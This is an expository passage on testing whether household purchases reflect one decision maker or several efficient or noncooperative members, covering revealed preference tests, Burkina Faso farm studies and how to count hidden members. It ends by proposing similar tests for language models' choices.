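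Mazzocco's test also cannot distinguish limited commitment from no commitment, as Theloudis and colleagues explain, because it shows only whether current news matters. Economists often took his rejection as evidence of limited commitment. In Dina and Emil's third year, food purchases rise under either limited commitment or none. An observer has to wait until the fourth year, when Dina's prospects are back to normal, to see whether the old offer still affects what they buy.

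Theloudis and colleagues built their test on this difference. They used two recent decades of data on married couples from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that follows the same families for many years. They treated unexpected changes in each partner's wage as news, and the hours each partner worked as behaviour. They also show how to separate a wage's effect on power from its usual effects. A partner who gains power from good news should work less, and the other partner should work more. Under limited commitment, old news should have effects in the same directions.

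Theloudis and colleagues found this pattern for both current and past wage changes, and rejected both full commitment and no commitment. The opposite effects on the two partners make the result more convincing, because if a past pay rise had only made the couple wealthier, both partners could have afforded to work less. They report that taxes, wealth and the ordinary responses to wages can't explain the pattern. Their test assumes that the partners cooperate and know each other's circumstances, so it does not apply directly to couples who hide income from each other.

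The average also hides large differences between couples. In many couples, wage changes did not affect power, as full commitment predicts, while others showed strong signs of limited commitment. Some couples may therefore come close to maximizing one fixed objective, even though the sample as a whole does not.

Revealed preference tests can check for a fixed plan without measuring anyone's outside options. In the GARP test, the value of an extra unit of money can differ from one occasion to the next in any way that makes the numbers fit. Someone who can save and borrow freely would move money to the year in which it is worth most, and this ties the values together. Let ρ_t be the prices in year t, discounted back to the first year by the interest rates in between, q_t the purchases and d the discount factor. A person who knows future prices and income and discounts at a constant rate must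 satisfy

U_s − U_t ≤ ρ_t·(q_s − q_t)/d^t

for every pair of years s and t. These are the same inequalities as in Afriat's theorem, except that 1/d^t has replaced the unknown value of money. A household can pass GARP and still fail this stricter test.

Adams and colleagues applied a test of this kind to a panel of Spanish households. They heavily rejected the model of a household as one agent with a constant discount factor for couples, but the model did much better for people living alone. When they let partners have different discount factors but kept the weights in the plan constant, the model could account for 97.2 per cent of the households in the sample. A smaller difference in patience was enough to explain the choices of older couples, which Adams and colleagues read as a sign that these couples were better matched.

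They describe the couples as time inconsistent, but Millner and Heal argue that the results support time consistency, which seems the better reading. A couple with different discount factors and constant weights on lifetime utility sticks to its first plan, just as Kate and Leo do when they wait for the better holiday. The data do reject a household with a single constant discount factor.

Errors in the survey could also make a consistent household fail. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, developed a test that allows for such errors, assuming only that people report their total spending accurately on average, and applied it to the same Spanish panel. An older version of the test, which treats the records as exact, had rejected constant discounting for people living alone. The new test did not reject it for them, but still rejected it for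 couples. Bad records are therefore less likely to explain the difference between the two groups. However, this doesn't show that the couples renegotiated, because spouses with different discount factors would also fail the test, even if their weights never changed.

The Spanish finding that nearly all households fit a model with constant weights need not conflict with the American results, because the two kinds of test set different standards. For each Spanish household, Adams and colleagues asked whether any pair of discount factors and any division of the purchases could make constant weights fit a short series of observations. A couple that has renegotiated could easily pass this test. The American studies pool many couples to test whether particular circumstances predict their behaviour. This can reveal shifts in power that are too small to produce a contradiction in any one couple's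 records, but it requires more assumptions.

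## Ruling out other explanations of a failed single-agent test

A couple whose purchases fit no single utility function may be two efficient partners whose weights change. But they could also fail the test because their tastes change, they each spend their own money without coordinating, or they waste part of what they have. The failure may also come from the data or the statistical method. Several of these explanations even satisfy SR1 or the proportionality restriction, which economists use to test for efficiency.

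### One person whose tastes move

Paula lives alone and buys food, clothing and travel. When food becomes expensive relative to clothing, she fears a shortage and wants food more than before. Her utility is

(0.2 + 0.4m) ln(food) + 0.3 ln(clothing) + (0.5 − 0.4m) ln(travel)

where m is 0.5 + 0.1 ln(p_food/p_clothing).

At every budget, Paula buys exactly what Dina and Emil buy when Dina's weight depends on the price of food relative to clothing. She therefore fails the symmetry test by the same margin as they do and satisfies SR1, even though she decides alone.

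SR1 can be derived without assuming a second person, as long as some number shifts the utility function and changes with prices or spending. Prices and spending enter Paula's utility function only through m, just as they enter the household's only through the weight in the general collective model of Browning and colleagues. If a poor harvest and a lorry drivers' strike both changed m, they would shift all her purchases in the same proportions, so she would pass the proportionality test too. If her tastes depended on two numbers that moved separately, her price responses could look like those of an efficient group of three.

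More data on total purchases can't show whether the buyer is Paula or a couple, so the observer needs evidence that the number measures power. Some comes from single people, who should fail the symmetry test if tastes often move with prices as Paula's do. In Canada, they passed. A change in divorce law also helps, because it gives a person without a partner no reason to buy different things. The best evidence links the change in behaviour to the member who gained. In the American study of unexpected wage changes, a partner who received good news worked less and the other worked more. A theory of changing tastes is consistent with that pattern but doesn't predict it.

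### Partners who spend their own money

The main alternative to an efficient couple is one in which each partner decides alone how to spend their own income. Rosa and Sam each have a utility of ln c + ln h, where c is that partner's private spending and h is the heating they share. All prices are 1. Each partner chooses how much to pay towards the heating, taking the other's payment as given, and they are in equilibrium when neither wants to change their payment.

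Rosa and Sam each pay for heating until another unit of it is worth as much to them as another unit of private goods. At that point, each person's spending on private goods equals the household's total spending on heating. With a joint income of 120, each spends 40 on private goods and together they spend 40 on heating. Both would be better off if each spent 30 on private goods and they spent 60 on heating, but each ignores the other's benefit from a warmer house.

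| Rosa's and Sam's incomes | Rosa pays for heating | Sam pays for heating | Total heating | Total private goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 70 and 50 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| 90 and 30 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 75 |
| 100 and 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 70 |

As long as Sam and Rosa both pay for heating, what the couple buys does not depend on who receives the income, even though they have no common aim. If 10 units of income move from Sam to Rosa, she pays 10 more for heating and he pays 10 less. *Non cooperative household demand* (Lechene and Preston, 2010) explains this by treating each partner as choosing the household's total heating. Sam spends 40 of the household's 120 on himself, which leaves Rosa 80 to divide between heating and her own goods, whoever earned the money. This pattern, called income pooling, is therefore not evidence that a couple agrees on anything. It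 ends when one partner stops paying for heating.

Partners with several public goods will rarely both pay for more than one of them, because if they both paid for two, they would have to agree exactly on how much one was worth in terms of the other. When they don't both pay for any of the goods, economists call the arrangement "separate spheres".

Price responses can often distinguish a couple who don't cooperate from an efficient one. Efficient partners affect each other's purchases only through the weight. Without cooperation, each public good is a separate way for one partner to affect the other, because Rosa's choice of it can change what Sam wants to buy. Lechene and Preston show that the Slutsky matrix is then generally the sum of a symmetric, negative semidefinite matrix and a matrix whose rank is one more than the number of public goods. *The Economics of the Family* gives a lower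 rank, at most the number of public goods. By Lechene and Preston's result, a couple with one public good who don't cooperate will usually fail SR1. Chiappori and Ekeland's converse implies that three efficient people could have produced the same responses around a given budget, so evidence for three decision makers could also come from two who don't cooperate.

Rejecting this model takes a lot of data. The observer has to know how many goods are public and needs data on at least five more private goods than public ones. With one public good, that means at least seven goods in all.

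Some couples who don't cooperate satisfy SR1 anyway. Suppose Rosa pays for all the heating, and the warmth of the house doesn't affect how Sam divides his money between food and wine. The household then buys what two people would buy if each spent a separate budget on a separate list of goods. An efficient couple with only private goods does the same, so we can't tell from Rosa and Sam's purchases that they buy too little heating.

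The proportionality test is even less able to detect a lack of cooperation. Chiappori and Naidoo (2020), in *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households*, study couples whose division of money the observer can't see. That division may depend on divorce law as well as pay, because partners who might separate consider what they would own afterwards. In separate spheres, every distribution factor affects spending only through the amount of money Rosa controls. The effects of any two factors are therefore proportional across goods, as they are when both work through a Pareto weight. The Mexican families who passed this test may have been efficient, but couples in separate spheres would have passed too.

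Chiappori and Naidoo derive further restrictions that most efficient couples violate. If Rosa alone pays for heating and buys more of it when she has more money, the household's heating reveals her budget. Let r(h) be the budget at which she buys h units. The household's purchases of private good i are then

q_i = a_i(r(h)) + b_i(x − r(h))

where x is total spending, and a_i and b_i give Rosa's and Sam's purchases as their own budgets vary. Differentiating gives

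(∂²q_i/∂x∂h)/(∂²q_i/∂x²) = −r′(h)

The right-hand side contains neither i nor x, so the ratio must be the same for every private good and not vary with total spending. The test works only if purchases respond nonlinearly to total spending, since otherwise the ratio is undefined. With one equation that economists often fit to survey data, private goods satisfy the restriction automatically, so the observer needs a second public good to test it.

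A simpler check uses a good that only Rosa consumes. If the couple is in separate spheres, total spending should not help predict her purchases of that good once the observer knows how much heating the household buys. *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households: Director's Cut* (2025), a supplement to the paper, gives an example with one public good and three private goods, one of which only one partner wants. Its formulas imply that couples in separate spheres who buy 4 units of the public good also buy 4 units of that private good, whether they spend 34 or 40 in total. Efficient couples with the same tastes and 4 units of the public good buy 2.4 units of it if they spend 28, and 3.2 if they spend 28.8. Among the efficient couples, those who spend more give more weight to the partner who wants that good.

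If a couple's purchases satisfy both proportionality and these further restrictions, Chiappori and Naidoo favour the noncooperative explanation, because an efficient couple would satisfy the further restrictions only by coincidence. That seems right if the test is precise enough to detect a violation. The observer should also check that a large transfer hasn't moved couples from paying jointly for a public good to separate spheres, since the two arrangements imply different restrictions.

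### Waste on family farms

A more direct way to look for inefficiency is to check whether a farming family could grow more with the same land and labour. If so, it could make every member better off whatever their weights, so the test doesn't require knowing their tastes. Udry's *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (1995; journal version 1996) applied the test in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives control separate plots.

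Between 1981 and 1983, survey workers visited 150 households in six villages about every ten days and recorded the labour, manure and harvest on 4,655 plots. Because of diminishing returns, an efficient family should farm two similar plots with the same crop equally intensively, whoever controls them. But Udry found that women's plots yielded about 30 per cent less than men's plots with the same crop in the same household and year. The estimated gap was about 20 per cent with a different form of the equation. Men and children worked much less on women's plots, and nearly all the manure went to men's.

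Udry estimated that by moving labour and manure between their plots, households could have grown 5.9 per cent more of the crops that both men and women planted. Moving labour and manure between households as well could have raised a village's output by 13 per cent.

He also checked several explanations consistent with efficiency. Women's plots were no worse than men's on the survey's measures of land quality. The gap persisted on plots within 100 metres of the home, where walking time hardly matters. The data did not reject the hypothesis that men and women farmed with the same technology. Children worked less on women's plots than on men's, which counts against the explanation that mothers accepted lower yields while teaching their children to farm.

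One of Udry's results fits efficiency better, because yields varied hardly more between different family members' plots than between one person's plots. Udry replies that a test for any kind of difference is worse at detecting a specific difference between men and women.

Rangel and Thomas (2020), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, found a similar gap between men's and women's plots in a 2014 survey of Burkina Faso. But the test also rejected efficiency when they compared plots belonging to one person. Nobody has to bargain over their own plots, so the test probably detects differences in the land that farmers know about and surveys miss. Rangel and Thomas also cite Markus Goldstein and Udry's finding that women left their plots fallow less often, which made the land less productive even after adjustment for detailed measures of soil fertility. But if women avoid fallowing because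 they fear losing unused land, the poorer soil may itself result from inefficiency.

Rangel and Thomas then tested what the same households consumed, using the land each person owned by title or inheritance as a distribution factor. They did not reject efficiency. The purchases of households with a single head were consistent with one decision maker, and those of monogamous couples without adult sons at home were consistent with two. Other households, including those of men with several wives, had up to three decision makers.

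Results from other studies of Burkina Faso differ. Dauphin and colleagues (2018) rejected efficiency using consumption data from about 500 households in one province. Rangel and Thomas object that the study had no price data and treated earnings as a distribution factor, although earnings also depend on how people use their time. Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) rejected efficient production in both nuclear and extended families, but in nuclear families, individual plots yielded almost as much as collective ones.

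The failure of the test on one person's plots seriously weakens Udry's conclusion, but neither it nor the consumption tests show that these families are efficient. Rangel and Thomas cite ethnographic studies reporting that husbands and wives in much of West Africa do not pool their money and are responsible for different areas of spending. Such couples may be in separate spheres, and could pass both the proportionality test and SR1 without being efficient. A family might also farm its land badly and then share the harvest efficiently.

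Udry offers a plausible reason for such waste. A woman who repeatedly lent land to her husband might lose her claim to it, and neither spouse can easily check how hard the other works. Weights that depend on the members' own choices also cause waste. In a model by Kaushik Basu that Browning and colleagues cite, for example, the weights depend on what each partner earns.

Suppose Rosa and Sam each earn 1 an hour and keep their own wages. They also receive 80 in rent, which they divide in proportion to the hours they work. Working h hours costs each of them the equivalent of h²/20 in money. If both work 10 hours, each gets 10 in wages and 40 in rent, minus 5 for effort, for a total of 45. But if Sam keeps working 10 hours, Rosa can raise her total to almost 52 by working 15. Sam has the same incentive, and they reach an equilibrium at 20 hours each, where each gets only 40.

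They may still spend their income efficiently once they have it, so a test based only on their purchases could miss the problem.

### Faults in the data and the method

Researchers often combine data from many households because they observe each one only a few times. This can make people who live alone look like a couple. If half of a sample is one kind of single person and half is another, their average purchases are half those of an efficient couple, one of each kind, who split their money equally.

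Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of two kinds of people, who buy the same amount of food. One kind buys 10 more units of clothing and would spend 20 pence more of any extra pound on food, while both kinds would spend the same share of it on clothing. If the price of clothing rises and the researcher bases the compensation on average purchases, the heavier buyers get 5 too little for each unit of the price rise, and the others get 5 too much. Because the heavier buyers spend more of any extra money on food, the average response of food purchases to the price of clothing comes out 0.5 too low. The response of clothing purchases to the price of food has no such error. The sample therefore fails the symmetry test but satisfies SR1, although everyone in it has a fixed utility function. A sample with more kinds of people can fail SR1 as well.

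*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, and M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent of the time. Under standard models of one person who chooses with some randomness, they should then have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84 per cent of the time, but they did so only 61 per cent of the time. Difficulty comparing the options could explain these percentages, but so could a mixture of people with different, perfectly consistent rankings. Si found that differences between people explained the failures in this experiment and another better than difficulty of comparison did.

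Researchers using household surveys usually allow for differences between households by adding an error term to each demand equation. Browning and colleagues object that this treats households with the same recorded characteristics as identical in both tastes and weights. Testing each household separately avoids this problem, but often leaves too few observations to reject any hypothesis.

An unrecorded good can also make one person's purchases look like those of a two-person group. Suppose a survey records Paula's purchases but not her free time, and she buys more ready meals and fewer ingredients when she is busy. For any fixed amount of free time, her purchases fit one utility function. If her free time changes with prices, that function shifts too, but only through one number, the amount of free time, so her recorded purchases can fail the symmetry test and still satisfy SR1. The observer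 can check for this by comparing people who work the same hours. The problem does not arise if free time doesn't affect how she divides her spending among the recorded goods.

Recording errors can distort the Slutsky matrix in the same way as treating total spending as given. If Paula forgets to record a bottle of wine, the survey understates both her wine purchases and her total spending, so wine appears to respond more strongly to spending than it does.

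As in the Canadian study, singles are a useful control for faults that should affect everyone, but not for those that affect only couples. For example, one partner may answer for both without knowing what the other bought. Couples may also differ more from one another than singles do, because each couple combines two people's tastes. As Hubner's results suggest, people in couples may also have different tastes from singles.

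Singles can also pass the test because their sample is smaller. Suppose the estimated mismatch between food and clothing is 0.05 in both groups, with a standard error of 0.02 for couples and 0.04 for singles. A test at the 5 per cent level rejects symmetry for couples but not for singles. The researcher should therefore test whether the mismatch is larger for couples than for singles. Following people as they marry or separate would give a still better comparison, although their needs may change at the same time.

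The table lists the explanations that remain after each result and a check that could narrow them down.

| Result | Explanations still standing | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Couples fail symmetry but satisfy SR1 | Efficient partners whose weights move; tastes that move through one number; separate spheres; a missing good; a mixture of households | Test singles in the same way, compare people with the same working hours, and look for a response to something that affects only power |
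| Singles fail symmetry too | Changing tastes, or a fault in the data or method | Use more flexible equations and test each household separately |
| Couples fail both symmetry and SR1 | Partners who don't cooperate; more than two decision makers; a fault in the data or method | Find out which goods are public and test for a higher rank with more goods |
| Two distribution factors have proportional effects on purchases | An efficient couple; separate spheres; tastes that move through one number | Hold one public good constant and test the further restrictions on couples in separate spheres |
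| The effects of the two factors are not proportional | A factor that also changes tastes; more than two decision makers; a poor demand equation | Try other factors, preferably ones that a lottery assigns |
| No distribution factor affects purchases | One maximizer; partners who want the same things; partners who both pay for the same public good | Look at larger shifts in income and at price responses |
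| Similar plots in one family have different yields | Inefficient farming, or differences in the land that the survey misses | Compare plots that the same person farms |

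## Inferring the number and nature of hidden members

Suppose an observer has dealt with the rival explanations as far as the data allow, and assumes that a group chooses efficiently and that its members' tastes are stable. The group's total purchases can then set a minimum for the number of members. They reveal the members' tastes only with some outside knowledge, such as who uses which goods, and even then usually only if the members' weights change.

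### Why the count is a minimum

In an efficient group, each weight that moves independently adds at most two to the rank of M, the matrix of price mismatches. The group must therefore have at least half the rank of M, plus one, members. If M has rank four, the group has at least three members.

The group may have many more members than the minimum implied by the rank, because the rank depends on how many independent ways power shifts, and an additional member need not add one. For example, a committee of twelve might be split into two blocs. If relative weights within each bloc never change, each bloc acts like a single consumer, and the committee's choices can't reveal more than two decision makers. The same is true if all twelve weights change but depend on a single number, such as the price of fuel. A member whose weight is always zero can't be detected at all.

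Members who agree can't be told apart either. Chiappori and Ekeland note that two decision makers with identical preferences always count as one. Identical here means that both rank every outcome the same way, including who gets what. Two people with the same selfish tastes can count as two, because each would rather have the last slice of cake.

Home production can also make a household appear, from its purchases, to have fewer members than it does. In the simplest version of Becker's model of the family, the household turns everything it buys into a single good and divides it among its members. However they divide it, they all want as much of it as possible, so they agree on what to buy. Chiappori and Ekeland extend the result to households that produce several goods. If a family of five buys eight kinds of goods but turns them into only two things, such as meals and clean clothes, its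 purchases satisfy the same condition as those of an efficient couple.

Distribution factors can also be used to count members, even when prices don't vary. They change purchases only by moving the weights, so they can shift the purchases of a group of k + 1 members in at most k linearly independent directions. If an inheritance, a new divorce law and a change in who receives a benefit shift a household's purchases in three such directions, the household has at least four members.

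A group's purchases don't put an upper limit on its number of members. Even the lower limit depends on the assumptions, since two partners who don't cooperate can look like an efficient group of three, and one person whose tastes depend on a single number can look like a couple.

### One agent or several

When a group's choices pass every test for a single utility function, the smallest number of members that could explain them is one. An efficient group of any size with fixed weights would also pass.

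One can reasonably call such a group a single agent. The household utility function predicts its purchases at every budget, and listing the members doesn't improve those predictions. We already apply this standard to individuals when we count Carol as one agent, even though she wants both food and wine and has to trade one against the other.

The group can also be described as several agents because it would behave differently if power shifted. The households in the earlier example all spend 40 of their 100 on food, 30 on clothing and 30 on travel. If a new law raises the first member's weight by 0.1, Dina and Emil spend 44 on food and 26 on travel. In the couple with a dominant partner, the first member prefers travel, so food falls to 36 and travel rises to 34. Two partners with the same budget shares don't change their purchases, and neither does someone who lives alone. Years of data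 on prices and purchases from before the law would not have helped anyone predict which of these would happen.

A shop can treat the household as one consumer when forecasting its purchases, as long as the balance of power between members stays the same. A government planning to change divorce law needs the group description, because the change may shift that balance. But the claim that the household has several members is then a prediction about circumstances outside the data, and it needs separate evidence.

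### Members that exist only on paper

Writing the group's utility function as a sum does not provide that evidence. Any utility function U is the average of U + g and U − g, where g is any other smooth function of the same goods. If g is small enough, both parts usually have all the properties that economists require of a person's utility function. Carol can then be described as a couple who disagree about g, whichever such g we choose.

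Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for systems such as language models, which produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. They treat any list of probabilities over outcomes as an agent whose utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Agents combine by adding their utilities with fixed weights. This means raising each agent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them together and rescaling the results to add up to one.

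Suppose a language model that has to name a drink chooses tea with probability 1/2, and coffee and juice with probability 1/4 each. We can split it into two equally weighted subagents:

| | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee lover | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Juice lover | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Square root of the product | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| After rescaling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

We could equally split it into a tea lover, with probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and a subagent that gives every drink the same probability. Lee and colleagues prove that such a split is always possible, with any number of subagents, all different from one another and from the whole. They consider the split substantive because the subagents are not copies. But the coffee lover and the juice lover differ only because we chose them that way, and the model's answers fit both pairs equally well.

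Lee and colleagues also study a stricter requirement, that every subagent expects higher utility from the combined probabilities than from its own. The coffee lover fails it because its expected utility is about −1.16 under the combined probabilities and −0.96 under its own. Some combinations meet the requirement when there are three or more possible outcomes, but none do when there are only two. The proof shows only that suitable subagents exist mathematically, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained network.

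Their formula suggests a more informative test. If a change in circumstances affected only the weights of n subagents, the log probabilities would change, apart from a constant, by a combination of n − 1 fixed patterns. An observer who made many such changes could count the patterns. The evidence for several members would come from changing the weights, as it does with households.

### Recovering what the members want

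For one person, perfect knowledge of demand is enough to recover preferences. This is not true in general of an efficient group, and *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2005) studies when it is. Total purchases don't reveal whether the members share the goods or consume them privately, and even if the observer knew this, infinitely many sets of preferences would still fit the purchases.

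In their proof for shared goods, Chiappori and Ekeland take any couple and subtract a small fraction of each partner's utility from the other's. Each original utility is then a positively weighted sum of the two new ones. Any change that benefits both new partners therefore also benefits both original ones, so every choice that was efficient for the original couple is efficient for the new one. The new couple buys the same things as the original couple, although its tastes and weights are different.

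Tess and Ugo spend their money on gardening, heating and records. When a new law raises Tess's weight, the shares of their budget that go to these goods change from (0.36, 0.30, 0.34) to (0.44, 0.30, 0.26). If both have logarithmic utility, many pairs of tastes fit these numbers, including the three in this table:

| Tess's tastes | Ugo's tastes | Tess's weight before and after the law |
|---|---|---|
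| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.43 and 0.57 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.51 and 0.63 |

Subtracting a fifth of each partner's utility from the other's and rescaling turns the top row into the middle one. An observer who assumed the top row would conclude that the law raised Tess's weight by 50%, while one who assumed the bottom row would conclude that it raised her weight by less than 25%.

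Now suppose the observer knows that only Tess gardens and only Ugo listens to the records, while both enjoy the heating. Then only the bottom row is possible, because every other row gives at least one partner a taste for something he or she never uses. The subtraction no longer works because it would make Tess care how many records Ugo buys, although she never hears them.

Chiappori and Ekeland prove that this kind of knowledge is enough in nearly all cases. If a couple shares every good except for one that only she uses and one that only he uses, their demand determines both partners' preferences. The exception is a weight μ that satisfies

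∂²/∂X_1∂X_2 ln(μ/(1 − μ)) = 0

where X_1 and X_2 are the amounts of the two exclusive goods, and μ is a function of the couple's purchases. Chiappori and Ekeland call such cases non-robust, because an arbitrarily small change in how the weight behaves can remove them.

But a weight that never changes satisfies the equation, so couples with fixed weights are an exception. If Tess and Ugo always divide their spending as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), their tastes could be (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) with equal weights, or about (0.67, 0.33, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0.75) with a weight of 0.6 on Tess. Even an observer who knows which goods each of them uses can't tell how much each cares about heating. The observer can detect a second member, or learn what the two want, only if the weight changes.

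If the other goods are private instead of shared, exclusive goods reveal how the partners divide the money, up to an amount that depends only on the prices of the remaining goods. This leaves some uncertainty about each person's tastes, but Chiappori and Ekeland show that this uncertainty never affects conclusions about whether a reform makes a given partner better or worse off.

A researcher can easily overlook these conditions, because a specific formula may appear to recover everything. Chiappori and Ekeland discuss a model of working hours and household spending by Richard Blundell, Costas Meghir and Chiappori. If both partners have logarithmic utility, the data determine every taste and weight in the model, with more equations than unknowns. Yet infinitely many other models predict exactly the same behaviour and can differ on who gains from a reform, so even a perfect fit would not make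 the estimates of the partners' tastes reliable.

### Vary the budget, then shift the power

These results suggest that an experiment on a group with hidden members should begin with many different budgets and at least five goods whose prices move independently. If the choices fit one utility function, the observer can reliably forecast purchases but doesn't yet know whether the group has several members. If they don't fit, the rank gives a minimum number of members, provided the assumptions hold.

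The observer should then change something that could alter the members' influence but not their aims, and repeat the same budgets so that any change in purchases comes from the intervention. If the price responses had mismatches of rank two, the observer can also use them to predict the direction of that change, since it must be a combination of the columns of M. If there were no mismatches, the observer needs two different interventions and can check whether their effects are proportional across goods.

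If the group's choices don't change after the intervention, there may be only one agent, the members may agree about the goods on offer, or the intervention may not have shifted any power. The goods should therefore include some that the suspected members would disagree about and, if possible, one for each member that nobody else uses. If the observer expected the intervention to favour Tess and the couple buys less for the garden, the observer has probably misjudged either the intervention's effect or Tess's preferences.

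Watching the members choose alone would also help, but the observer would need to see the same members both alone and together, because Hubner's rejections show that using other people as substitutes is risky.

### Choices made by language models

Researchers have started to test language models the way economists test consumers. In the procedure that Andrews (2026) describes in *Revealed Rationality*, the researcher gives the model a role (such as a shopper), states prices and a budget, and asks it to divide the money among several goods. The researcher repeats this with many different prices and budgets, then checks the answers against GARP.

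Much of the existing evidence comes from simpler tasks. Andrews reports that a 2023 study found GPT-3.5 almost perfectly consistent but offered it only two goods at a time. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to divide points between only two accounts at 25 different budgets. They scored each run of 25 choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means the choices satisfy GARP. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.99, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, averaged at least 0.95.

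A single agent or any group with fixed weights could produce these scores. The scores don't rule out changing weights either, because each run has its own score. If a different member controlled each run, every run could still score 1. Data on only two goods always pass both the symmetry test and CARP, so researchers can't use these data to test for an efficient pair.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to act as people of different ages, sexes and occupations, which changed the models' preferences but not their consistency. The same pattern appears in a couple when the weight on each partner's utility depends only on how income is divided between them. Changing the division changes what the couple buys, but the purchases made at any one division fit a single utility function. A persona might therefore shift power between members that are always present, or it might replace one set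 of aims with another.

Evidence from inside a model can help us infer its hidden members. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a simple formula to predict from a model's internal activity which tasks it preferred as its usual helpful assistant, then applied the formula to other personas. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the formula's predictions correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's actual preferences. The personas therefore seem to share part of the mechanism that ranks options, although they rank different options highly. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying agent whose preferences persist in every persona. These results fit a change of aims slightly better than a shift of power between fixed members, but the correlation is too weak to decide between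 the two explanations.

Other studies assume a single chooser. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers a model's willingness to pay from its answers to 240 dilemmas. It avoids a standard method that allows for decision makers with different tastes, because it studies only one model. That may be a sensible simplification, but it means the estimates are not evidence that the model has only one set of preferences.

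In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) come closest to counting hidden members. They repeatedly asked seven models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. If a model had one ranking and made independent random errors, its choices would follow the rule that Si tested with snacks: when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule by more than chance could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. A formula in which each answer follows one of several rankings, chosen at random, often predicted the choices better than a formula with a single ranking.

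The number of rankings is not a count of members, though. For the model OLMo 3 7B, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for half-lives and 4.9 for city sizes. Questions about city sizes have correct answers, so those rankings look more like different sources of error than parties with different aims. Chawla and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as comparisons along several dimensions, and make no claim about what happens inside the models. Their formula also differs from an efficient group's behaviour, because in the formula a single ranking decides each answer, whereas an efficient group can settle on an option that is no member's favourite.

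Nobody seems to have tested the collective model on a language model's choices. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a category called "collective rationality", but it measures how well several copies of a model cooperate or answer questions together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out a further difficulty: revealed preference theory assumes explicit budgets, while tests of language models often treat the prompt as a stand-in for one. Andrews's procedure avoids this by stating the prices. A collective test could build on it as follows:

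| In a household study | For an AI system |
|---|---|
| Goods | Five or more activities or causes that compete for a fixed allowance |
| Prices | The points that one unit of each activity costs |
| Total spending | The allowance |
| Distribution factor | In a group of models, how many votes each has or which one speaks last |
| Exclusive good | An outcome that only one of the suspected members cares about |
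| People living alone | A single model with fixed instructions |

Distribution factors are the hardest to find for a single model. A persona won't work as one, because it specifies the model's preferences. Andrews recommends keeping the role the same within each batch of questions, which makes sense here too. If the model acts for two clients, the researcher could swap the order of their wishes in the prompt without changing the wishes themselves. This might change the clients' influence without changing their aims, but the researcher would have to check it against another factor, for instance by testing whether the two factors have proportional effects. If the clients hold different beliefs, the model's observations can also change their weights, so these observations should stay the same throughout.

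Averaging answers over many runs can also hide that a single ranking decided each run. If the ranking varies between runs, the average can look like an efficient couple's purchases, just as the average for a sample of two kinds of single people can. The researcher should therefore also test each run separately, with enough budgets in each that the answers could fail the test.

Unlike economists who study families, AI researchers can check the test on groups they have built themselves. They could give two models different, known preferences and combine their choices using a known weight that depends on prices. If the test didn't detect at least two members in such a group, there would be little reason to trust its result on a system with unknown parts.
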